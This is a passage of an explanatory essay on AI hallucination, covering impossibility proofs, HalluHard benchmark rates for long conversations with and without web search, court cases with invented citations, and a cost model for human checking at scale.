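Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no future model can escape hallucination. One of their proofs lists every possible model and every possible question. It then defines the true answer to the first question as something other than what the first model says, the true answer to the second as something other than what the second says, and so on. Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. (They also claim that every model fails infinitely often, but the printed proof contains a slip and again catches each model only once. A list that repeats every model endlessly would repair it.)

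Another proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can tell, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop. A model that always answers yes or no to such questions must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. The researchers add that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of facts that follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a system without hallucinations is easy to build. It could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. They consider errors inevitable only for base models, which have to imitate text.

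The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Both proofs show that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues don't dispute, but neither shows that a model has to give a false answer when it could decline. The first proof defines the truth as whatever the model did not say, so "I don't know" counts as an error, and the halting proof allows only yes or no. Because the first proof defines the truth to contradict the models, it also implies nothing about birthdays or drug doses in particular.

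Kalai and colleagues have the better argument if hallucination means a confident false statement, which is the definition most users care about. But their database with a calculator would be a poor assistant. They cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover everything valid. The practical question is therefore how many useful answers a developer has to give up for each false one avoided. Qwen lost nearly one useful answer for each false one avoided. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% shows that a leading company can now get a model to decline most questions it can't answer correctly, though the published figures don't show how many correct answers were lost as a result.

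### Long conversations, with and without web search

People rarely use a chatbot the way AA-Omniscience tests one, with a single short question and no tools. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations that began with questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines or programming. After each of the first two answers, another model asked a follow-up question. Outside programming, a judging system picked out individual claims and fetched the sources the model had cited for them. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. In programming, it looked for invented packages and functions, and failed the whole response if it found one.

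| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| The same, with web search | 30% | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 54% | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| The same, with web search | 38% | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |

Web search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, but did not lower GPT-5.2's rate on law. At a rate of 30%, an answer with five claims contains an average of 1.5 unsupported claims.

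Search eliminated most invented sources. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7%, and the share not supported by the cited source from 84% to 30%. Most of the remaining errors therefore cite a real paper for something it doesn't contain, and a reader who only confirms that the paper exists will miss them. One cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

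When the models had to cite sources, they made more errors in later turns. Their input included their earlier answers, and they repeated 3–20% of the faulty references from the first turn. In programming, the error rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

In a separate test with short questions, the models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. This fits the theory about facts seen only once in training. A model that has seen a little about a real work has some chance of guessing right, but a made-up title matches nothing it has seen.

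The percentages don't measure falsehood exactly, because a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. The judging system also disagreed with human annotators about the content of 12% of claims, while two annotators disagreed with each other about 7.5%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, given how much AA-Omniscience scores have risen.

### Invented citations in court

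Courts have produced the best public record of hallucinations that caused trouble. Lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents that cite cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, collects the resulting decisions in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material.

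The database listed 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. It had grown 17-fold in about 17 months, adding about four cases a day.

More lawyers now use language models, and more judges know what to look for, so the increase doesn't mean that the models got worse. The count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. It also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

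Specialised tools reduce hallucination but don't eliminate it. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. The library also mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

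In legal cases, the opposing side has a strong motive to look up every citation. Few people have as strong a motive to check a chatbot's summary of a medical guideline or its draft of a school report, so similar errors there are much less likely to be recorded in a database.

### A low rate multiplied by a billion users

If people ask $N$ questions and a model has accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $h$, the number of wrong answers is

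$$N\times(1-A)\times h.$$

More than a billion people now use AI. Suppose a billion of them each ask one factual question a day. The accuracies below are assumptions, because everyday questions are easier than benchmark questions. The two hallucination rates are those of Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Accuracy on everyday questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 28.5 million |
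| 95% | 4% | 2 million |
| 99% | 57% | 5.7 million |
| 99% | 4% | 400,000 |

Even in the last row, the chatbot gives 400,000 false answers a day. If one in a thousand led somebody to a harmful decision, a system with 3.4 nines of reliability would cause 400 harmful decisions daily. Most false answers do little damage, though, and the total doesn't account for what people would have believed without the chatbot. Some would have found the right answer elsewhere, and others would have relied on a friend who was wrong. Chatbots also have no human baseline like Waymo's, so it is hard to apply the total-harm standard to them as a whole. Researchers can still apply it to a narrow task by giving people and models the same cases.

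A human check makes a given error rate tolerable when checking costs less than the errors it prevents. If $p$ is the chance that an output is wrong, $L$ the harm of an undetected error and $k$ the share of errors that the check catches, checking pays when its cost is below

$$p\,k\,L.$$

Suppose an invented citation costs a lawyer $10,000 in penalties and lost trust, and that 1% of a model's citations are invented. A brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one invented citation. Checking a citation takes a few minutes, or about $10 of the lawyer's time. If checking catches 90% of invented citations, it prevents an expected loss of $90 per citation, and it would break even at an invention rate of about one in 900. For a trivia question where an error costs a dollar, the expected saving is less than a cent, so the user can reasonably skip the check.

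The lawyer's check works because the right answer is easy to look up and a day's delay does no harm. It works much less well when the citation is to a real case that doesn't support the argument, since the lawyer has to read the case to find that out. It also depends on the lawyer doing it. The filings in Charlotin's database come from people who could have looked up the citations and evidently didn't, and readers may grow more careless as errors become rarer.

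Near-perfect reliability is too strict a requirement for drafting, brainstorming or any other work that a competent person will read before using. It is much more appropriate when an answer leads directly to action, such as when software sets a drug dose without a pharmacist's review.

The hardest cases arise when ordinary people ask about a symptom or a legal deadline and have no expert to consult. Most of them can't judge the answer, and many ask a chatbot because a professional is too expensive or unavailable. A refusal may leave them with nothing, so a model that abstains too readily also does harm. But when a wrong answer could damage somebody's health or lose them their home, a model that has somewhat less knowledge but abstains when it lacks the answer is a better choice than one that has more knowledge but gives false answers to over half of the questions it can't answer correctly.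 Gemini 4 Carbon appears to be the first kind.
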